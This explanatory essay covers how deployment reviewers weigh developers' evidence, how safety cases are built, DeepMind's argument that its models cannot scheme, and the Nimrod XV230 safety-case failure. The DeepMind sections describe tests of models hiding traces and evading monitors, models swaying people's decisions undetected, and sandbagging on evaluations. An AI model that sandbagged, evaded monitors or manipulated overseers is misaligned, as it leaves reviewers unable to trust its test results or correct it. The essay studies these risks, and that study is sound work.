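A reviewer who isn't suspicious enough may still reach the right decision if someone else has a motive to expose what the developer hides. Milgrom and John Roberts found in 1986 that competition between interested parties can protect an unsophisticated decision-maker if their interests are sufficiently opposed, but that competition alone is not generally enough. In the running example, an opponent with an *L* above 36 would present every failed test and the 0.3 developer would present every passed one, so even a trusting reviewer would see all the results. The opponent must have the same access to the results as the developer, which an outside critic seldom has.

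The reviewer also needs time to hear both sides. Landa (2019), in *Information, Knowledge, and Deliberation*, points out that transparency helps when people have too little information but may make things worse when they have too much. In a register of several hundred tests, a reviewer might not find the few that matter.

Glazer and Rubinstein asked what rules a listener should set for a debate if she can hear only two arguments. In their example, each of five equally important facts favours one side or the other, and the side with more facts in its favour should win. In a deployment decision, the facts might be findings on five kinds of risk. The developer and an opponent know all five findings, and the reviewer knows none of them. Neither side can lie, and each can raise only findings in its own favour. Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many of the 32 possible combinations of findings lead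 to the wrong decision under each debate format.

| Format | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One side speaks and wins by showing any two findings | 10 |
| One side speaks and must show two from findings 1 to 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both sides show one finding at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| One side shows a finding and the other answers with one, under the best rule | 3 |

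Splitting the findings into two groups helps because a developer with three favourable findings always has two in the same group, while a developer with only two often has one in each. Letting an opponent reply helps a little more, but only if the reviewer accepts only specific replies. For example, if the developer opens with finding 1, the opponent wins only by replying with finding 2, and if the developer opens with finding 3, only by replying with finding 4. Any other reply implies that the required finding favoured the developer.

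The strength of a reply therefore depends on the argument it answers, even though all the findings are equally informative. People seem to judge replies in a similar way. In one experiment, 38 students imagined defending the claim that education has improved in most capital cities, against someone who had shown that it got worse in Bangkok. They could answer with evidence that it had improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels, and half of them chose Manila. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. The paper calls for more experiments. In a safety review, the equivalent would be a developer that answers a bad result on cyberattacks with a good one on medical advice. A reviewer can reasonably suspect that the developer has no good result on cyberattacks.

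The same paper mentions a format that never leads to the wrong decision. One side lists three findings it claims are in its favour, and the other side wins if it can show that any of them is not. A developer with at least three favourable findings wins by listing them, while a developer with fewer has to make a false claim, which the opponent will expose. The reviewer checks at most one finding. The format works because the developer has to commit to specific claims that an informed opponent can refute. *Debates and Decisions* also cites Lipman and Seppi, who argue that a listener can believe a party's claims unless someone refutes them, even if the parties can prove rather little.

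Often no opposing party has the facts, and the reviewer must check the developer's claims herself. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can verify only one of two things a speaker tells her. Suppose a developer has two safety scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the reviewer should approve the model only if they add up to at least 1. If she always checks the first score, the best she can do is approve when it is at least 0.5, and she is wrong a quarter of the time. If she lets the developer choose which score to show, she should require a score of at least two-thirds, and she is wrong one time in six, the lowest error rate any rule can achieve. If she kept the threshold at 0.5, she would again be wrong a quarter of the time, because the developer would show its better score and many weak models would be approved.

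Random checks sometimes do better than rules that don't use chance. Suppose there are three findings, each good or bad, and deployment is justified when at least two are good. The reviewer can ask the developer to name two good findings, then check one of them at random. Of the eight possible combinations of findings, she gets 1.5 wrong on average, compared with at least 2 under any rule that doesn't use chance. Glazer and Rubinstein also proved that the reviewer doesn't need to be bound to the best rule, because following it is her best response to how the developer behaves under it.

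A developer that wants approval may not always show a reviewer its strongest result. *Selected Facts* examines a speaker who always wants approval and chooses which facts to show a listener, who approves if the average is high enough. In the outcome that is best for the speaker, she doesn't always show her strongest fact, so the listener has to consider that she may be understating her case.

Debate formats can also favour one side. In *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, Spiegler models debates over several issues at once and finds that arguments against an option influence the outcome more than arguments for one. Some arguments against both the status quo and a sweeping change still end up favouring the status quo. If deployment reviews work this way, and withholding a model is the status quo, an objection that applies equally to releasing and withholding it could still prevent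 its release.

### Arguments that contain no new facts

Many arguments in a safety review point out what follows from things the listener already accepts, rather than reporting a finding. Hafer and Landa (2007) model this kind of argument in *Deliberation as Self-Discovery and Institutions for Political Speech*. The listeners in their model haven't worked out everything their own beliefs imply. Any argument that convinces them does so because it follows from those beliefs, so they don't need to trust the speaker.

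The test that the developer ran six times is an example. Suppose a reviewer knows that the developer could try six times and would stop at the first pass, but she treats the pass as though it came from a single test. She puts the probability of danger at 0.027 and is ready to approve. An opponent then takes her through the calculation. She learns no new facts, but her probability rises to 0.105 and she changes her mind. She can check each step herself, so the opponent's stakes don't matter. She could accept the calculation from the developer too, but the developer has no motive to offer it.

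According to Landa, when an argument fails to convince a sophisticated listener, she asks why a speaker with every reason to persuade her couldn't find a better one, and becomes more doubtful of the speaker's position. A less sophisticated listener just treats the argument as irrelevant. Speakers therefore risk less with unsophisticated audiences and will offer them more arguments, which makes those audiences likelier to hear one that connects with what they know. An expert panel may hear fewer arguments, because its members will hold a weak one against the speaker.

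The advantage for less sophisticated listeners shrinks if they hear only one side. Someone who leans towards a policy and hears only arguments for it may keep supporting it even if none of them convinced her and an argument she never heard would have changed her mind. The same could happen to a board member who already favours a launch and hears only from the product team.

It may be better to give some speakers more time than others. Hafer and Landa find that, under plausible assumptions about how arguments and preferences are spread through a society, people are best informed when speakers have unequal resources and those with more extreme positions are put first. They modelled political speech, so the result may not apply to a small review panel. If it does, a panel with one hour would learn more from the launch's strongest supporter and strongest opponent than from colleagues with moderate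 views.

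## How a written safety argument is built and checked

In the last example, a reviewer could accept her opponent's correction without trusting the opponent, because she could check every step. A safety case sets out a developer's whole argument for deployment so that reviewers can check each step too. If they doubt the conclusion, they can point to the step they reject.

### The parts of a safety case

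*The Uses of Argument* (1958), by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, gives the best-known account of how everyday arguments are structured. It separates a claim from the data that support it, and both from the warrant, the general rule that connects them. When a developer says that a model is safe enough to release because it passed a test, the warrant is that models which pass this test are rarely dangerous. Backing is a reason to accept the warrant, such as trials of the test on models already known to be dangerous. A qualifier, such as "probably", shows how strong the conclusion is. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant fails, for example if the developer ran the test six times and reported only the pass.

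Safety engineers arrange these parts as a tree. They divide a top claim about the whole system into sub-claims, and keep dividing until they have evidence for each one. The two common notations for drawing the tree, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), differ mainly in vocabulary.

| What the part does | Toulmin | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| States what others should believe | Claim | Claim | Goal |
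| Says why the support is enough | Warrant | Argument | Strategy |
| Points to test results and other facts | Data | Evidence | Solution |
| Defends the reasoning itself | Backing | Side claim | Justification |

GSN also has symbols for context and assumptions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation by 2014.

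*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. "The model is safe" doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't specify the model version, who will use it, what tools it will have or which harms count. The developer has to supply these details as context before anyone can judge whether the claim is true.

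Gaps are hardest to see in the reasoning between levels. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a claim that a testing process is sound. The claim rests on three sub-claims: the method for judging results is reliable, the procedure is sound, and the software under test is the software that will run. These make the claim plausible, but something else could still go wrong with the tests. To close the gap, the developer adds a side claim that nothing else threatens the process, which also needs evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step closed this way where possible, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide". While a case is unfinished, the developer can use a side claim to note that something is missing.

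They also ask whether evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure takes the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, subtracts the chance of seeing it if the claim is false, and divides the result by the sum of the two chances. For the 90% accurate test in the running example, a pass scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8. If dangerous models passed as often as safe ones, a pass would score 0, no matter how many models had passed.

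A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a report that a user got the released model to write working malware. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true. For example, the developer may have tested last month's version of the model instead of the released one.

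People who have spent months building a safety case are badly placed to find its defeaters, the objections that would undermine it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend that the team attack its own argument, then bring in uninvolved colleagues, and then outsiders. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of prosecution and defence partly cancel out. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. If nobody can refute a defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it in the argument, including the top one. The developer can repair the system, repair the argument, or record a residual doubt, which means assessing the remaining risk and openly accepting it.

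### DeepMind's argument that its models cannot scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes a safety case about scheming. A model schemes if it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes the case in detail and then critiques it.

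DeepMind made an inability argument, meaning it argued that the model lacks the abilities it would need to do harm. In other safety cases, developers accept that a model could do harm but argue that safeguards would contain it or that it can be trusted. With an inability argument, the developer doesn't have to prove that the model's aims are good. DeepMind's top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm in its internal deployment even if it were misaligned, meaning it had unintended aims. The dangers DeepMind considered were sabotage of code, research and people's decisions.

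The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge and seek more.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| To cause severe harm, the model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans | Ordinary workplace oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, and AI systems would face comparable oversight |
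| It would also need basic situational awareness | Expert consensus |
| The model lacks that level of stealth | It does worse than people on five test tasks |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness | It fails eleven test tasks |

If the model needs both abilities to do severe harm, DeepMind has to show only that it lacks one of them.

In one of the stealth tasks, the model has to do something forbidden and then hide the traces. In another, it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. The others test whether the model breaks rules strategically over the long term, how it responds to patterns in oversight, and whether it can steer a person towards a bad decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the cover-up and evasion tasks. But in the decision task, current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

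In nine of the eleven awareness tasks, the model had to realise that it needed to change a configuration file to finish a job. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs. Models did not reliably discover and get around the hidden limits. DeepMind concluded that the models were "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming, and expected this to hold for their immediate successors over about four months.

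DeepMind listed many defeaters for its own argument. The tasks might be too hard or too specific to predict behaviour elsewhere. There were few human scores for comparison, and DeepMind said to take them "with a pinch of salt". AI systems work faster than people and have more chances to do harm, so they might need less stealth. Economic pressure might also lead companies to watch AI systems less closely than they watch employees.

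### What the external reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then modelled the deployed system, identified four ways it could cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. It also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case has not established its conclusion.

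DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also found that DeepMind had mainly tested the language model in isolation. They described the deployed system as having eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. Some of the other components could supply what the language model lacks. For example, stored notes from earlier sessions could tell it a good deal about its situation.

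They also rejected the premise that a harmful model needs both stealth and awareness. A stealthy model without awareness could learn what it needs from its instructions, and a model with awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. On this view, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both abilities.

The premise about human oversight rested on a short analogy, and the reviewers offered counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but they show that a single approved change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage. The reviewers also mention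 the French bank Société Générale, a closer parallel because a trader there deliberately hid his positions.

The tests provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks had the same pattern, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tasks, they thought only the cover-up and evasion tasks gave meaningful support. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities the tasks measured, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

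The reviewers judged the case by the standard for one that supports a deployment decision, but could not establish whether DeepMind had used it that way. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public document that describes the model, cites the case. But in a version of its safety framework published later, DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The case may therefore have informed the Gemini 2.5 decision, or it may have been only research. If it was research, the lack of a detailed description of the deployment is less of a fault, but the weaknesses in its premises and tests count either way. The reviewers also called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deployment, and they could criticise it in such detail because DeepMind was open about it.

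### Models that recognise tests

Both DeepMind and the reviewers list the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. It is an undercutting defeater because the scores stay the same but no longer show what the model can do. DeepMind's case is especially exposed to it because a model with high situational awareness might realise what the awareness tasks are for and deliberately fail them, giving the same result as a model that lacks awareness.

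In the running example, suppose a third of dangerous models recognise the safety test and always behave well during it, while the rest still pass 10% of the time. A dangerous model then passes with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. After a pass, the probability of danger is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72) = 0.10, which is the public's limit. If more than a third recognise the test, a pass no longer justifies deployment. Even if the test made no other mistakes, the probability of danger after a pass would only fall to 0.077.

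A developer needs different evidence to remove this defeater, such as tests that look like ordinary use, training designed to bring out hidden abilities, or an examination of the model's internal workings. The reviewers said DeepMind had taken no measures against sandbagging, but they didn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had sandbagged. They wanted proof that it had not, which may be impossible to provide for a current model.

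### How doubt adds up

Suppose a safety case rests on four claims that must all be true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, she can be 81% (0.95⁴) sure that all four are true. If they are not independent, her confidence is still at least 80%, because four doubts of 5% add up to at most 20%. It could be as high as 95% if the same circumstance would make all four claims false.

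| Necessary claims | Confidence in each | All true, if independent | All true, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 80% |
| 7 | 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 7 | 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 80% |

Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied both calculations to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% sure of its conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% sure of each of its seven components. They doubted that anyone could be that confident when the components include judgements about future events, and a full safety case would have many more than seven.

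Alternative lines of argument can raise confidence instead. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks stealth and, independently, 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If DeepMind is right that the model needs both abilities to do severe harm, only one of these claims has to be true, and she can be 96% sure that at least one is. If the reviewers are right that either ability is enough, both claims have to be true, and her confidence falls to 64%. The same test results leave 4% or 36% doubt, depending on whether the model needs both abilities, which no test examined. The possibility of sandbagging also lowers the 96% figure, because sandbagging could explain the failures on both sets of tasks. If it were the only source of doubt, the two claims would be true or false together, and her confidence would be 80%.

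Confidence in an argument is not the same as the probability that the model is safe, since a model can be safe even if the argument for it is wrong. If an argument depends on four independent claims, each held with 95% confidence, the chance that it is broken is about 19%. Suppose that the model is certainly safe if the argument holds. If a broken argument would leave the reviewer with her original 20% estimate of danger, the overall probability of danger is only 4%, and the public would deploy. If a broken argument means the model is certainly dangerous, the overall probability is 19%, and the public would hold back. The public's decision changes when a broken argument implies a 54% chance of danger. A confidence figure is therefore hard to use unless the developer also says how likely danger is if the argument fails.

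### Whether to put numbers on confidence

Barrett and colleagues compare a safety claim to a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sunshine for tomorrow while knowing from past forecasts that one in twenty such predictions turns out wrong. AI developers have almost no record of safety cases that turned out right or wrong, so they estimate the chance of error by judgement. Barrett and colleagues propose adapting the Delphi method, which combines expert opinions, by having several language models act as the experts and give probabilities. Others can repeat this procedure and inspect the reasoning, but getting the same answer again doesn't show that it is accurate, especially if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

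Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence and showed that such methods can give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer ratings such as low, medium and high, though they find it useful to try a range of numbers. DeepMind's reviewers also declined to publish numerical estimates. They found that weighing the evidence made them think harder about it, but the resulting ratings were not directly useful.

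A single probability also cannot distinguish a reviewer with strong evidence on both sides from one with no evidence, since both might say 50%. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) discusses two systems that represent uncertainty separately, subjective logic and Dempster-Shafer theory. It cites earlier work concluding that real safety cases might need more complex rules than subjective logic's basic ones. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), some practitioners report using confidence assessments in deployment decisions, while others find the results hard to interpret and act on. Timing is also a problem, because an assessment may be useless if done early and overwhelming if done late.

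Numerical confidence estimates are more useful for deciding which sub-claim to work on next than for showing that the total has passed some threshold for deployment. In their cyberattack example, Barrett and colleagues assumed confidence of 60%, 90% and 80% in three sub-claims, which gives 43% overall if the sub-claims are independent. Raising the weakest to 90% would bring the total to 65%, while making the strongest certain would bring it only to 48%. This ranking holds even if each estimate is off by several points, but whether the total passes a threshold is much more sensitive to such errors.

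### AI researchers and safety engineers

Some safety engineers think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following the practice it refers to. Feakins and colleagues criticise work that includes the paper by Buhl and colleagues, whose definition of a safety case many AI reports use. Their main complaint is that AI researchers begin too late, testing a finished model and arguing that it is safe because the tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout design, and test flights without crashes are only part of the argument for their safety.

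In the engineers' approach, a developer lists hazards before building anything and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. It then removes the hazards it can, reduces the rest, and keeps the record up to date until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues sketch a GSN case with two hazards: a model that hides its real aims, and a model that helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer must show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons, it would explain that it can't remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data. It would then train the model to refuse requests for help with these weapons, and add further safeguards because that training is imperfect. Someone with the authority to do so then accepts the remaining risk.

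They also find faults of technique. In one published cyber safety case, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They argue that AI researchers who don't adopt the methods of other industries can't cite those industries' success as a reason to use safety cases.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues against assessing a model apart from its use. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The proposed safety case combines arguments about the ethics of using the system, the safety of the whole system, and the models inside it, and treats general-purpose models separately. One example is a system that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers have to account for the clinical risk of giving a particular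 drug to a patient with high blood pressure when they train the model. A separate argument about the model would miss this risk, as would testing only whether a general-purpose model could help build a weapon.

AI researchers can reply that the older methods depend on conditions that don't hold for AI. Lee and colleagues note that engineers traditionally specify what a system should do and can usually trace a failure to a component. Developers of large AI models discover many of the models' abilities only after training. They often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they compare the system with what people used before. A company that builds on another firm's model may also find that the firm has changed the model. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will struggle with such systems.

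The two sides disagree mainly about how much a record of careful development can add to testing, which the engineers accept as necessary. An aircraft engineer can predict much of what a change to a wing will do, but an AI developer usually has to train the model to find out what a change does, so a good development record can't replace tests of the result. It can still show whether the test results can be trusted. DeepMind's reviewers pointed out that test results for one version are weak evidence about a later one unless someone controls the changes between them. A model that helps write the testing software might also be able to tamper with it. Both problems concern the developer's procedures, and further tests of the model will not resolve them.

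The lack of evidence that safety cases work is a problem for both their supporters and their critics. Habli and colleagues warn that a case can degenerate into paperwork, as a review found after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence because building a case harms people's reasoning. The engineers reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development. Their worked case is an illustration assembled from published research, and no developer has used it for a real deployment decision.

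### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A sound safety case doesn't help much if the person who decides on deployment can't follow it. Writing a good case used to be evidence that somebody understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this evidence is no longer reliable, because companies work under time pressure and AI systems can write coherent documents that nobody has thought through. They propose that decision-makers receive the case and also show their understanding.

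The proposal calls for two documents. The Understanding Basis extends the safety case by giving reasons to think the case explains enough for the decision at hand, including which simplifications it makes and why they are close enough to the truth. The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering. She should be able to explain each of these in her own words, reason from the evidence to the conclusion, predict what would change under different conditions, challenge it, and say how it would need to be revised. In the running example, she should be able to say that one pass would not justify deployment if the model had been 60% likely to be dangerous beforehand.

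No executive can master every test, so the statement allows her to rely on other people's understanding if she gives reasons for trusting them. She also lists what she does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. She may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. But if the conclusion depends on an assumption she can't assess, she must resolve the gap, justify relying on someone else, or not decide. Suggested ways to check her understanding include having her defend the case without AI assistance and find the flaw in a plausible argument that a machine wrote.

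Barrett and colleagues tried the method by playing the roles in a fictional robotics company that was deciding whether to use an AI coding agent. They found that using the method changed the system and the decision as well as the argument. They have not yet given the tests to any decision-makers, so it isn't known whether people who do well on them make better deployment decisions.

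## How written safety arguments fail

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod fleet had a completed safety case. The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that if the people responsible had prepared the safety case with proper care, they would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

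### Three organisations and one open hazard

The danger built up over two decades. The manufacturer ran a hot-air duct through a compartment next to a fuel tank in about 1969, added a second one there in about 1979, and fitted permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. The ducts reached 400 degrees, and fuel that overflowed during refuelling or leaked from a coupling could run onto them. The compartment had no automatic fire suppression.

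Three organisations prepared or checked the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which describes what each organisation did.

| Organisation | Its job | What it did |
|---|---|---|
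| BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer | Identify and assess the hazards | Left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Manage the work, approve it, and deal with the remaining hazards | Failed to read the reports carefully, approved them, and rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable" |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Advise independently | Approved the work without reading any of the reports |

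BAE Systems had left the hot ducts, hazard H73, open and unclassified, but at handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished the job. The project team then settled the outstanding hazards itself, on grounds that Haddon-Cave called inadequate and unrealistic, and classified H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot duct burst on another Nimrod. Such an event is a defeater for any claim that the ducts were a tolerable risk, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call".

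A reader could have seen that the work was unfinished without understanding aircraft. If 40% of the entries were open, a reader who looked up five at random would have had an 8% chance of finding no open ones. With ten entries, the chance falls below 1%.

BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how the company had applied its procedures. Army Technology reported that Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that his side had made mistakes in the hazard assessment. Haddon-Cave singled out ten people for significant criticism, including two former heads of the ministry's logistics organisation. He had worked in ministry premises with some staff on loan from the ministry, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought his conclusions and his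 naming of incompetent people left no doubt about his independence.

### Why nobody stopped it

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case seemed like a formality. But 30 years of flying is weaker evidence than it sounds. A fleet with a 10% risk each year of losing an aircraft to a fire of this kind would still have a 4% chance of getting through 30 years without one. Even a perfect record therefore rules out only a yearly risk of roughly 10% or more, at the usual 95% confidence level. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for just 12 years when work on the safety case began, and 12 years without a fire rule out only a yearly risk above about 22%. The RAF was also flying the aircraft harder as they aged, so the early years became weaker evidence about the later ones. An AI developer that cites a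 year of use without a serious incident is relying on the same kind of record, which starts again with each new model.

The length of the safety cases made their thin reasoning harder to see. Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) lists a dozen faults he found in military safety cases generally. Consultants wrote at great length, often to justify their invoices and to give the report a "thud factor" when it landed on a desk. They gave minor hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and some had never seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. Haddon-Cave had seen Goal Structuring Notation diagrams that were yards long, and warned that people find comfort in complexity. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, had written in 2008 that a coloured, hyperlinked diagram can make both its author and its readers overconfident,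 though the number of boxes doesn't show how good the argument is.

The way the ministry bought the work gave nobody much reason to find more problems. A contractor's job ends when the customer approves its report, and every open hazard delays that approval. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had rushed and cut corners. In his 2017 speech he recalled that the customer approved the supposedly finished safety case during a PowerPoint session. He also called the work "entirely outsourced", although his own review records that the ministry's team carried out the last phase. By then the team had, in the review's words, "outsourced its thinking".

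Three approvals then looked like three separate checks. Suppose one careful reading has a 70% chance of catching a fault like H73. Three independent readings would have a 97% chance, but if the second and third organisations rely on the first, the chance stays at 70%. The first organisation also had the most to gain from finishing. In the deployment example, a developer's silence can do little harm to a reviewer who treats a missing test report as a failed test. The Nimrod reviewers instead treated an unassessed hazard as acceptable.

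The people with the most at stake had no part in any of this. Very few of the aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew that the safety case existed, and shared stakes can improve a decision only if the people who have them can see the argument. Sir Clive Loader, the air force's commander-in-chief of Air Command, later said that any review must include them, because they knew most about how the aircraft flew and had the greatest personal interest in its safety.

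Haddon-Cave also blamed the conditions they all worked in. From 1998 the ministry reorganised repeatedly while trying to cut its logistics costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer told him that officers who wanted promotion had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they needed to be on top of the budget. Haddon-Cave did not think the people were indifferent to safety, and he rejected the coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach".

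Most of these faults were already familiar. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London began publishing its findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started. Cullen heard that railway companies relied on consultants to write their safety cases and that the documents were bureaucratic. A former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

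### The remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change who wrote them and what they were for. He wanted the ministry to stop buying them from industry and prepare them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one short document and one risk register, and staff would keep both up to date throughout the aircraft's life. He also wanted to rename the document a "Risk Case", because writers of a safety case start by assuming safety when their job is to manage risk. It would have to give "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, rather than the compelling case that the system was safe required under the old definition.

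McDermid and Kelly at York had given him related advice about old systems. They thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that someone should have written decades earlier. They recommended looking for hazards, identifying those that lacked adequate controls, and spending money on the worst of them.

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, by his count in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), and the government accepted almost all of them. A new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, opened in April 2010. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry reviewed the idea of risk cases and rejected it. The authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still covers "Air System Safety Cases", and its worked example starts from the claim that the aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment.

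The manual does guard against some of the old faults. It splits the top claim in two, with one part covering whether the aircraft is safe to operate and the other whether crews are operating it safely. It warns that a claim to be safe in all operations and environments is unrealistic. In the worked example, the claim that written orders deal with the hazards assumes that someone has identified every credible hazard, and the manual requires the case to justify that assumption elsewhere. It also points out that allocating enough flying hours "on paper" to keep crews in practice is only half the argument, because the crews must be able to fly them. It is harder to establish how far these changes have improved decisions, since a fleet can go years without an accident even under a bad system.

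### Leveson's objection

Some critics think the requirement to argue for safety is itself a problem. The best known is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) starts from the large differences in how regulators decide that a system is safe enough and what evidence they require. Her main objection, which other researchers have cited since 2011, is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read unclear evidence the same way. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look in different places than engineers who have to find out how it could kill someone. Leveson has also suggested that the bias spreads to the regulator, who follows the document's reasoning instead of challenging it.

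Bias of this kind does damage even if nobody lies. In the running example, 26 of every 100 models fail the 90% accurate test. Suppose engineers who expect their models to be safe find an innocent explanation for half of these failures, such as a badly worded prompt, and record them as passes. Of the 87 models that now pass, 11 are dangerous. The probability of danger after a pass rises from 0.027 to 0.126, which is above the public's limit of 0.10. Once the engineers explain away about 35% of the failures, the probability reaches that limit and the test has no value to the public. The engineers may have exactly the public's stakes and honestly report mistaken beliefs, so models of cheap talk would not predict this problem. A rule that the developer must hand over the original results, with every reclassified failure marked, would let a reviewer judge the explanations.

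Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod accident as evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's list of problems closely matches Haddon-Cave's. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe, and cites the Nimrod report as blaming safety cases for much of the accident. But Haddon-Cave himself said both that safety cases had become "positively dangerous", because they lulled people into false security, and that they were invaluable if properly used. His finding that a competent safety case would have saved XV230 counts against abandoning them, though it is a judgement about what would have happened.

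### What the advocates reply

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at York and advocate their use, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They argue that other criticisms rest on false premises, including the idea that engineers only ever write the safety case at the end of development. That reply is less convincing for AI, because Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers mostly do start the safety case after the model exists. The Nimrod's safety case was also written late, three decades after the aircraft entered service.

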